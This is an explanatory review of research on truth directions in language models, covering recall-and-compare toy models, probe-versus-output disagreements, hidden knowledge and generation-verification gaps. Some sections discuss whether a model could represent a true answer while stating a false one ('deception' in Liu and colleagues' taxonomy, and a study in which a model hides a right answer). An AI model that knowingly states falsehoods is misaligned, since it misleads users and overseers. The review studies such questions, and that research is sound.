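| Length of the vector | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Position marker after normalization | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for "Tokyo" after normalization | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score for "Paris" after normalization | 0 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "Tokyo" | 94% | 35% |
| Probability of "Paris" | under 1% | 35% |

The false statement reduces the model's confidence in "Tokyo" in two ways. Dividing by a larger number flattens the distribution, and the recalled "Paris" still competes with "Tokyo" because the text contained no "Paris" to cancel it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this construction, the correct attribute is as likely as the leftover one after a false statement and more likely than any other after a true one.

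The truth direction comes from the effect of normalization on the position marker. The marker is 1 in both texts before normalization, but afterwards it is larger when the earlier statement was true than when it was false, so a linear probe can read the truth value from this one coordinate. Without normalization, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones, because the vector is just the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore have the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A linear score would give the two true statements the same total as the two false ones, so it couldn't put both true ones above a cutoff and both false ones below it.

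### Recall first, judgment later

The researchers then trained every part of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, on texts with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model predicted the correct attribute on over 99 percent of the true texts. It also gave that attribute a probability near 1 on the false texts, where this prediction was usually wrong. A linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model's confidence on false texts began to drop.

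For thousands of batches, the model had near-perfect recall and high confidence in its answers, but a linear probe could find no truth judgment, so accurate answers don't guarantee that a truth direction exists.

Some falsehood in the training data seems necessary. Raising the share of true texts to 99.9 percent only delayed the encoding, but at 100 percent it never appeared. This is probably because a model trained only on true texts can learn to predict the last token without using the first pair. In the simpler version, whose attention is fixed, the structure formed even without false texts.

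Small transformers trained on natural sentences went through the same two phases. The sentences came from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where a person was born, and the researchers paired true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. They trained each model on one relation at a time and left open whether the encoding carries over to other relations. In the toy model, the signal depends on the length of the whole vector, so one might expect the same direction to serve every relation. If so, the toy mechanism could explain the general truth directions described in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* more easily than the narrow ones.

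The phases are much less distinct in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on strings of statements in which those before the last were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model got the final answer right, how much higher the entropy of its prediction was after false context than after true context, and how well a linear probe distinguished the two contexts.

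| Training step | Correct answers | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

By step 3,000 the entropy gap had reached two fifths of its final size, although the model could recall only a quarter of the facts. The researchers suspect this is because a large model is exposed to new facts throughout training. If each fact went through recall and then judgment at its own time, the average would rise smoothly. The table can't confirm this because it has no data on individual facts. Normalization is the part of the toy model with the clearest mathematics but the least support in a real model. The researchers found no evidence that it creates the linear separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many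 layers.

More training may not improve truth judgments steadily. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true or false claims (such as that the Renaissance began in Japan), then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths (such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there). During pretraining, the models' answers switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

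### Following single facts

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 individual facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, at 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Each fact appeared in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and verification, in which the model judges a statement true or false. If every format drew on one shared store, a fact the model could already retrieve in one format should be available in a second as soon as the model had learned to handle the second format. The fact was not available in 47.9 percent of the testable cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.3 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version.

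The direction of transfer fits the idea that recall comes first. When the model could already produce a fact in one of the generation formats, it could also verify the fact on time in 76 to 94 percent of cases. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, with facts learned in a format that only requires recognizing the answer carrying over to formats other than verification in 3 to 42 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 90 percent for facts learned through generation. The high verification rate may partly reflect timing, because the model learned that format late, after it had had more time to learn the facts.

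A second experiment is harder to reconcile with recall-and-compare. For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needs for that combination and little else. In an OLMo-2 model tested on countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8 percent. If verification depended on the same recall as an open question, switching off the set for one should also reduce accuracy on the other.

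However, the search penalized any set of components that affected other formats, so it would have left out components that recall and verification share. Verification was also the hardest format to isolate, scoring 0.25 on a measure where 0 means a perfectly separate set, against an average of 0.11 for the generation formats. And the toy model contains a reverse lookup, from "Paris" to France, which an open question about France does not require. The experiment rules out a single store that serves all formats equally, but not a comparison that uses some shared recall.

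### From judgment back to confidence

In the toy model, the judgment of one statement changes the model's confidence in the next answer. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama-3-8B, using 128 sets of sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the right language was about 4.55 times lower than after true ones. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so low confidence in an answer can reflect the preceding text rather than missing knowledge.

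They then steered the model by adding three times the mass-mean truth direction to every position at layer 11, where their probe was most accurate. This tended to raise the probability of the right language, even after false sentences. The result may not hold in other settings, because *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the same steering can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Part of the effect could also come from the text's probability rather than its truth, as in Marks and Tegmark's steering tests.

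In this account, truth judgment and answer confidence are different quantities, but each affects the other. The attribute a model recalls for France determines how it judges a sentence about France, and that judgment changes its confidence in an answer about Japan. Training on the artificial texts demonstrates both links. In Llama-3-8B, the steering result supports the link from judgment to confidence, but the link from recall to judgment is still a hypothesis.

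*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers another possible explanation for why false sentences lower confidence. It proposes that models group the sources of their training text into personas with shared features, and use these to distinguish true statements from false ones. An encyclopedic style, for instance, could mark a reliable source. Personas can't easily explain the Llama result, because the true and false sentences differed only in the language they named. A model could identify the false ones only by using information about the people in them.

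The other account is imitation. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models worked examples with correct or incorrect labels and read predictions from intermediate layers. The models behaved similarly with both kinds of examples in early layers, but after a critical layer, accuracy with the incorrect examples fell progressively. Removing late-layer attention heads that copy false information from the earlier examples reduced the effect, so these heads appeared to be part of the cause. The toy model predicts a flatter distribution after false statements, whereas copying should favor the wrong answers in the prompt. The higher entropy in Pythia fits the toy model, but copying several wrong answers could also raise entropy.

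### Do false statements cluster?

The co-occurrence hypothesis is a claim about real text, and the direct evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed 71,274 event mentions that annotators had marked as either certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1 percent were marked "certain not." If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both be in that group 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high, which the researchers interpret as evidence that false assertions cluster in news articles.

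However, the corpus builds on 4,480 Wikipedia documents, not news articles, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, assembled for a different task. More importantly, the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to rely only on the text and to ignore outside knowledge. If an article correctly reports that a driver was unable to stop in time, the event "stop" is labeled as certain not to have happened, although the sentence is true. The statistic therefore shows that events that did not happen cluster within documents. False claims may well cluster too, but this corpus can't show whether they do.

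The toy data also contain only random errors, while many real errors are systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability across all the solutions his generator could produce, so a model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent. When one consistent false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of four sizes scored between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 to the false solutions being shorter. A single false rule constructed differently did lose some probability, so consistency isn't the only factor.

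Krestnikov measured which solution the models preferred and did not probe for truth, but the result is relevant to recall-and-compare. In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject. If a misconception is common and consistent enough for the model to recall it instead of the fact, the comparison will label the misconception true and the correct statement false.

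### Where recall is not enough

Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one route to a truth direction and probably not the only one. Their toy data include neither the many relations nor the logical dependencies found among real facts. Still, if truth directions depend largely on recall, they should be strongest where recall is enough to check a statement. Poulis and colleagues found broadly this pattern, with truth directions that were reliable mainly for factual recall and became unreliable when a judgment required the model to compute and store intermediate results.

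Truth judgments built from recall should weaken when the model cannot recall the fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single truth axis in small language models. The gap between them widened as the model failed to produce a larger share of the facts. This is consistent with the single axis depending on recall, but it also suggests that the full probe can use other information that correlates with truth.

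Some of that information may come from the answer itself. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from each question's key words in 12 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-70B, and measured how a probe's predictions changed on four sets of questions. The paper argues that in one type of case, the truth signal comes from the content of the model's answer and doesn't depend on that flow. Recall-and-compare can't produce such a signal, because without the question there is no expected answer to compare with.

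## What does it mean when a probe and the model's own answer disagree?

A language model asked whether Sting is a police officer may give "yes" a high probability while a probe on its activations favors "no". Liu and colleagues, who use this example, note that several earlier papers had compared such cases to human deception, in which a person knows the truth but says something else. To find out how often the comparison fits, they looked at how confident the probe and the output each were and which was right.

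### Three kinds of disagreement

They call a disagreement *confabulation* if the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and *"deception"* if the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Only "deception" could mean that the model believes one thing and chooses to say another, and a footnote says the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for that. *Heterogeneity* means that the probe and the output do well on different questions. The probe can then have higher overall accuracy simply because it does well on the larger group.

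The experiments used two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three datasets. BoolQ has yes/no questions from web searches, SciQ has science exam questions (reduced to one right and one wrong option), and CREAK has true and false claims written by crowdworkers. To query the model, Liu and colleagues compared its probabilities for the two possible answers. The probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's vector after the question and answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

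| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, query | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, query | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-J, combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The last row uses a weighted average of the two probabilities,

$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}$$

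with the weight $\lambda$ chosen on 500 separate questions. If the probe recovered everything the model knew and the output only distorted it, adding the output back in shouldn't help. On SciQ it removed a sixth of the probe's errors, which is evidence of heterogeneity. On both BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

### Why confident contradictions were rare

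The probe's confidence matched its accuracy well on all three datasets. GPT-J's output probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe's advantage often comes from better calibration on uncertain answers rather than from a larger number of confident, correct answers.

Suppose that on 100 yes/no questions, the output assigns 0.95 to one answer and the probe assigns 0.55 to the other. If the probe is calibrated, it is right on 55 of them and the output is right on 45. The probe is then barely more accurate than a coin toss, but someone who looked only at the output's 55 errors might conclude that the model represented the correct answer internally each time.

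Calibration also limits how often a probe can be confident at all. A calibrated method's average confidence in its preferred answer equals its accuracy, and with two options this confidence is never below 0.5. If we count 0.9 or more as confident, the share $f$ of confident answers must satisfy

$$0.9 f + 0.5(1-f) \leq \text{accuracy}$$

For GPT-J on BoolQ, a calibrated probe could therefore be confident on at most 31 percent of the questions. On SciQ the limit is 97 percent, but the model's output was right 84 percent of the time and fairly well calibrated, so the model made few confident errors for the probe to contradict.

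CREAK was the only dataset with a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors. The limit there is about 53 percent, and the output was at chance level. If the output had confidently preferred one label for every claim, it would have been wrong about half the time, and up to about a quarter of all claims could have counted as "deception" even though the output reflected no judgment of any of them. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template per dataset and expect that better prompts would substantially change the mix of disagreements, especially on CREAK. Both models also scored 61.8 percent on BoolQ, which suggests that both may have given the more common answer almost every time.

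### Trained probes and untrained queries

The probe had a large number of labeled examples to learn from, and the query had none. For single-token labels such as "true" and "false", the query is itself a linear classifier. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{false}}) \cdot h\big)$$

where $h$ is the final vector before the label and $w_{\text{true}}$ and $w_{\text{false}}$ are the output head's weights for the two tokens. Pretraining fixed this direction, and no later step corrects a general bias toward one label. The probe's direction and offset were both fitted to the dataset in question.

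Some of the probe's good calibration also comes from the fitting. When logistic regression reaches the minimum of its loss, the derivative with respect to the offset is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's score for training example $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The average score then equals the share of correct answers in the training data, whatever the activations contain. Good calibration on similar data is therefore weak evidence that the model has a calibrated estimate of its own.

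Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs and then queried it. The fine-tuned model beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percent on SciQ and 4.0 percent on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 percent ahead on BoolQ. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because fine-tuning may add abilities the original model lacked. But it shows that much of the probe's advantage can disappear once the model is also trained on labeled examples, so that advantage alone is poor evidence of concealed knowledge.

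They also infer from the combined method's success that the model must encode some of the information nonlinearly, where a linear probe would miss it. That doesn't follow, because the query uses the vector before the answer and the probe uses the one after it, so the combined method may succeed simply by drawing on two positions.

### Right answers among the samples

The evidence for a mismatch is stronger in newer models. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" only once, but the probe chose "Blaenavon".

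The probe was trained on the vector at the last token of the answer, for example the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.85 at that position, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the whole response and 0.74 for P(True). The table shows how often each way of choosing an answer gave the right one, in percent.

| TriviaQA questions, by what the 30 samples contain | Plain decoding | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
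|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right | 88 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, but right at least once | 11 | 0 | 53 |
| Right and wrong about equally often | 32 | 50 | 78 |
| More than ten different answers, right at least once | 23 | 38 | 56 |

The jump from 11 to 53 percent is less impressive than it looks because these are by definition questions on which the most frequent answer is wrong and the right one is available. On the Welsh question, always choosing the rarer answer would also have worked. The questions with two evenly matched answers are a better test because frequency doesn't help there, and the probe still got 78 percent right. On questions that the model mostly answered correctly, however, the probe did ten points worse than choosing the most frequent answer.

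With the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe scored 62 percent on TriviaQA, slightly below plain decoding at 63, but on math problems it scored 60 percent while plain decoding scored 25. Probes trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than the best score computed from output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific encodings of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

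None of this establishes "deception" in the sense of the 2023 taxonomy. The probe selects the highest-scoring answer even if that score is 0.1, so it can pick the right answer with low confidence.

A right answer can also lose for a purely mechanical reason. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that failed on factual questions although the first token of the right answer was decodable from their middle layers. The model outputs that token only if the margin

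$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

is positive, where the $z$ are raw scores at the final layer and the rival is the strongest other token. Raising the final vector's support for the right token to the level typical of successful answers put it first in the majority of failures, in most of the models. Most of the full answers were still wrong. In this account the right answer simply has too little support at the end, and there is no need to assume a second judgment that the model conceals.

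### Signals that separate in conversation

A probe and an output that agree about a first answer may disagree as soon as the user replies. In the October preprint *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked four measures of confidence on the same transcripts: the confidence the model stated in words, the length-corrected likelihood of its answer, P(True), and a probe trained on first answers and then left unchanged.

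In one test, Qwen2.5-7B answered TriviaQA questions, and the user then disputed each answer and proposed a wrong one. The table gives the AUROC and the expected calibration error for 195 questions, before and after the user's message. To compute the calibration error, Tran sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\right|$$

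Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$ and $n$ is the total.

| Measure | Calibration error, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best calibrated of the four methods on first answers, as in 2023, but it ranked them no better than likelihood or P(True) did. After one message from the user, P(True) was better than the probe at both calibration and ranking. The probe's advantage in calibration evidently depended on the text being similar to its training data. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error after the message, but it was still about 0.3 too low on average.

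When the user merely asked the question again, the probe's scores for answers that stayed wrong rose by 0.32 on questions outside its training data. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B but did not replicate in four other models. Most of the work is exploratory, and the table covers only one model, one dataset and one type of message. The main lesson is that a result for one measure of confidence may not apply to another.

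Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 count of joint probe and output confidence on models of this generation, so how their disagreements divide among the three categories remains untested. *DECK* (2026) sorts the errors of newer models such as GPT-4o by how consistent and confident the answers are, but it doesn't use a probe. Confident contradictions are possible in newer models. In von Klinski and colleagues' game, several probes ranked true answers above false ones that the model was almost certain to give. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reports that a model's internal recognition of a right answer stays high when the model hides it, but drops when researchers remove the knowledge by "unlearning". Neither study measured how often such disagreements occur in ordinary question answering.

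### Knowing only that an answer is wrong

Rejecting one answer to a yes/no question amounts to accepting the other, but rejecting one answer to an open question can leave many others possible. If a model has $K$ equally plausible candidates, it will be right with probability $1 - 1/K$ when it calls any one of them wrong. For an unknown birthday, that is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

Gekhman and colleagues caution that a probe may classify single answers well by using a representation of uncertainty rather than factual knowledge. Suppose a probe scores an answer 0.99 whenever the model knows a person's birthday and 1/365 whenever the model is guessing. Across many people, it would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly. But for an unknown birthday it would give every date the same score, so it could not identify the right one. Evidence of knowledge therefore requires ranking all the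 candidate answers to one question.

Some of the signal in real probes seems to be of this general kind. Before Mistral-7B-Instruct had produced any answer, a probe on the last token of the question predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the answer would be right. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the vector at that token encodes the model's general ability to answer the question.

The model's output can carry similar information. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain on 81 answers that were still wrong after the user had asked again. It abstained on 94 percent of them, compared with 62 percent of the answers that had stayed right. When asked the same 81 questions in a fresh chat, it got none right. The model's behavior reflected some doubt about its wrong answers, but there was no sign that it could correct them.

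If probes mostly detect such doubt, they should miss errors that a model makes without it. To test this, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, blocked attention to the subject of each question and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They labeled an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers. One example is the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city the model strongly links to him. For LLaMA-3-8B, detection methods had an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93 on the other, "unassociated" errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. The definition selects errors that depend on the subject much as right answers do, so some of the overlap between the two is built in. But other interventions, on the subject and last-token vectors, also showed that the model processes right answers and associated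 errors similarly.

A single overall score can hide this weakness. When a test pools two kinds of errors, the AUROC is the average of the separate values, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors made up 16 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's errors. With AUROCs of 0.60 for those and 0.90 for the rest, the pooled value would be

$$0.16 \times 0.60 + 0.84 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$$

which looks like good detection of errors in general. For the most popular subjects, associated errors were about 29 percent of the total, so a detector would do worse on the people and places that users are most likely to ask about.

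## Can a model recognize an answer that it would not produce?

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks the right answers to a question above the wrong ones. This works with any kind of score, so it can be used to compare answer confidence and truth judgments directly.

### Counting pairs

For one question $q$, let $A$ be the set of right answers, including different wordings, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. Every right answer forms a pair with every wrong one. For a scoring method $S$, the measure is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

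$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

Random scores give about 0.5, and a value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one. The full definition also averages over all phrasings of the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question.

$K$ depends only on the order of the answers to one question, so it doesn't matter that answer probabilities have to add up to one and truth scores do not. The measure also removes one advantage that trained probes had in the 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues, which was a fitted offset. The offset shifts the scores of all the answers to a question in the same direction, so it leaves $K$ unchanged.

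By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant.

### The Volvo B58

One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called B58. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's scores for two right answers and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

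| Answer | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1 |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. Correcting for length lowers this to two. P(True) orders five pairs correctly. It ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", which counts as a miss, but it ranks "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

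$K$ can be perfect without a confident judgment. With a cutoff of 0.5, this probe would reject both right answers, and in its closest pair "Volvo" scores only 0.080 to 0.065. The case would therefore not count as "deception" as Liu and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a confident probe. P(True) is confident but hard to interpret, since it gives more than 0.9 to both "BMW" and "Volvo" although only one of them made the bus.

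### What 1,000 samples left out

The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, took one more from plain decoding, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it, which was necessary on 64 percent of the questions. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged which answers were right. Exact string matching would have missed 60 to 81 percent of the right ones, depending on the type of question.

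The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its lead over the best output score averaged 40 percent, with 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. These differences are relative, so going from 5/8 to 1 on the Volvo question is an increase of 60 percent.

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 7.2 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. The paper's introduction gives 9 percent, apparently by a looser count. The probabilities were probably well below 0.01, since an answer with a probability of 0.003 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

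Luck is an unlikely explanation. The paper's counts imply that a spouse question had over 200 different candidates on average, so a random order would seldom put the right one first. But the 7.2 percent makes up only about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong, and on most of the others the probe didn't identify the right answer either.

To see what this knowledge is worth in practice, the researchers let several methods choose one answer from the samples.

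| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added to the samples | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

The probe gained 2.5 points over plain decoding and 1.4 over answer probability. Adding the missing reference answers to the samples gained another 8.3 points, so the probe could recognize some right answers that the model never proposed. The last row shows a more common failure, in which the model proposed a right answer but the probe picked a wrong one. This happened in nearly half of the 44.3 percent of questions that had a right answer among the samples. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing when it produced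 the right answers that the probe passed over.

### Two gaps in one study

P(True) ranked answers better than answer probability did in every setting, with or without the correction for length. This difference can be seen in the model's outputs without examining its activations. It is an example of the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well it recognizes them.

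P(True) was always the best output score, so the headline figure of 40 percent measures the probe's lead over P(True). It compares two truth judgments, one from the model's outputs and one from its activations, and does not involve answer confidence. Llama's figure is only 14 percent because its P(True) was already good. The probe's lead over Llama's answer probability was considerably larger.

The choice of candidates also puts answer probability at a disadvantage. The comparison includes wrong answers only if the model sampled them, so they usually have a noticeable probability, but it always includes a right answer. When the researchers had to add the reference answer, its probability was likely to be lower than that of most of the wrong answers, which pulls $K$ toward 0. P(True) does not have this disadvantage, so the 40 percent figure is more reliable.

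### Only the probe received training

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with labeled answers, while the prompt for P(True) contained no worked examples. The probe may therefore have learned the task better without having access to more knowledge.

The probe can't have learned the facts from its training questions, because the researchers removed test questions from the training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody appeared as both the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question. A probe trained on half as many questions did almost as well, which suggests that it needs the labels only to find a direction that already separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, and paired the model's own right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. This teaches the probe to tell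 answers to the same question apart, rather than to detect whether the model knows the answer.

These precautions support the claim that the activations contain the information, but they don't show that no output score could express it. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the main comparison covers three. The researchers also tried asking for a score in words, which worked poorly. A P(True) prompt with worked examples would be another obvious candidate, since Kadavath and colleagues found that examples improved its calibration, although better calibration doesn't always mean better ranking. The comparison of ways to choose an answer doesn't include P(True) at all.

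The training pairs could also have taught the probe to prefer probable answers or cleanly spelled names. The right answer in each pair came from plain decoding and the wrong one from high-temperature sampling, so the right answer was usually more probable. A probe that preferred probable answers would do badly on answers the model never produces, so this preference can't explain the 7.2 percent. The right answers also matched the spelling in Wikidata, the database behind the questions, while high-temperature sampling can produce garbled names. A probe that preferred clean names would favor the added reference answers, which also come from Wikidata. Adding correct answers from *other* questions as wrong candidates would test for this, because they have the same form as the reference answers.

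### How training opens the gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied where the generation-verification gap comes from. They distinguish gaps in factual recall from computational ones, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and aesthetic ones, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. Tracing both generation and verification to particular training sentences is practical only for facts.

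To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on only these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

In every model, verification improved before generation did, so for a time a model could reliably judge a fact but not produce it. This gap was not visible in the training loss. More training usually closed it, although in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, it remained until the end. During later training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

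The order was reversed in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, where accurate recall came thousands of batches before any truth encoding. The two results are compatible, because the toy model had to learn how to judge statements, whereas the fine-tuned models could already answer yes/no questions and lacked only the new facts. But the fine-tuning result is a problem for a strict version of recall-and-compare, in which a model has to recall the right answer before it can judge a proposed one. The comparison must at least be able to work with an answer that the model recalls too weakly to produce.

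It doesn't follow that the model stores each fact twice. If a question has one right answer, the expected number of wrong answers that score higher is

$$(1-K)\,|W|$$

With $K = 0.99$ and 1,000 wrong candidates, about ten wrong answers rank above the right one, so a model that outputs its top candidate gets the question wrong. Yet the same score ranks the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 99 percent of the time. A single signal that gradually strengthens would therefore pass a verification test long before a generation test. $K$ avoids this problem because it evaluates both kinds of score on the same pairs.

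A signal of this kind doesn't explain what happened when the researchers replaced the old answer to a question with a new one in all the training sentences. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. The total confidence across possible answers is fixed, so raising it for the new answer lowered it for the old one, but the new sentences don't state that the old answer is false.

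The gap also appears in large commercial models. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50 percent of the time. It accepted 80 percent of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, and if the two judgments are independent, the model sides with the right person alone in

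$$0.80 \times 0.88 \approx 0.70$$

of the cases and with the wrong person alone in 2.4 percent. It accepts both scores in about 10 percent and neither in about 18 percent.

Davidson and colleagues also used songs on the Billboard chart to look for outdated answers in these models. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same rank a week earlier or later. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks were about as hard to reject as songs from earlier weeks, which looks more like confusion between closely associated facts than a failure to discard an old one.

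In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on hard exam questions, which depend largely on reasoning. On 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose faster at validating other models' answers than at answering, going from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3. But when most answers are wrong, a model that rejects everything gets a high validation accuracy. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. If 90 percent of the proposed answers are wrong, a validator must be more than 90 percent accurate to count as useful.

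### Should the two scores agree?

One response to the gap is to train it away. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, defined consistency as a high correlation between a model's confidence in an answer and its verdict on that answer, over all candidates and not just the ones it would produce. Both scores are log-odds:

$$l_G = \log\frac{p(a \mid q)}{1 - p(a \mid q)}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

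For long answers, $l_G$ uses only the first token. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on a task about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, but 0.19 among the correct answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

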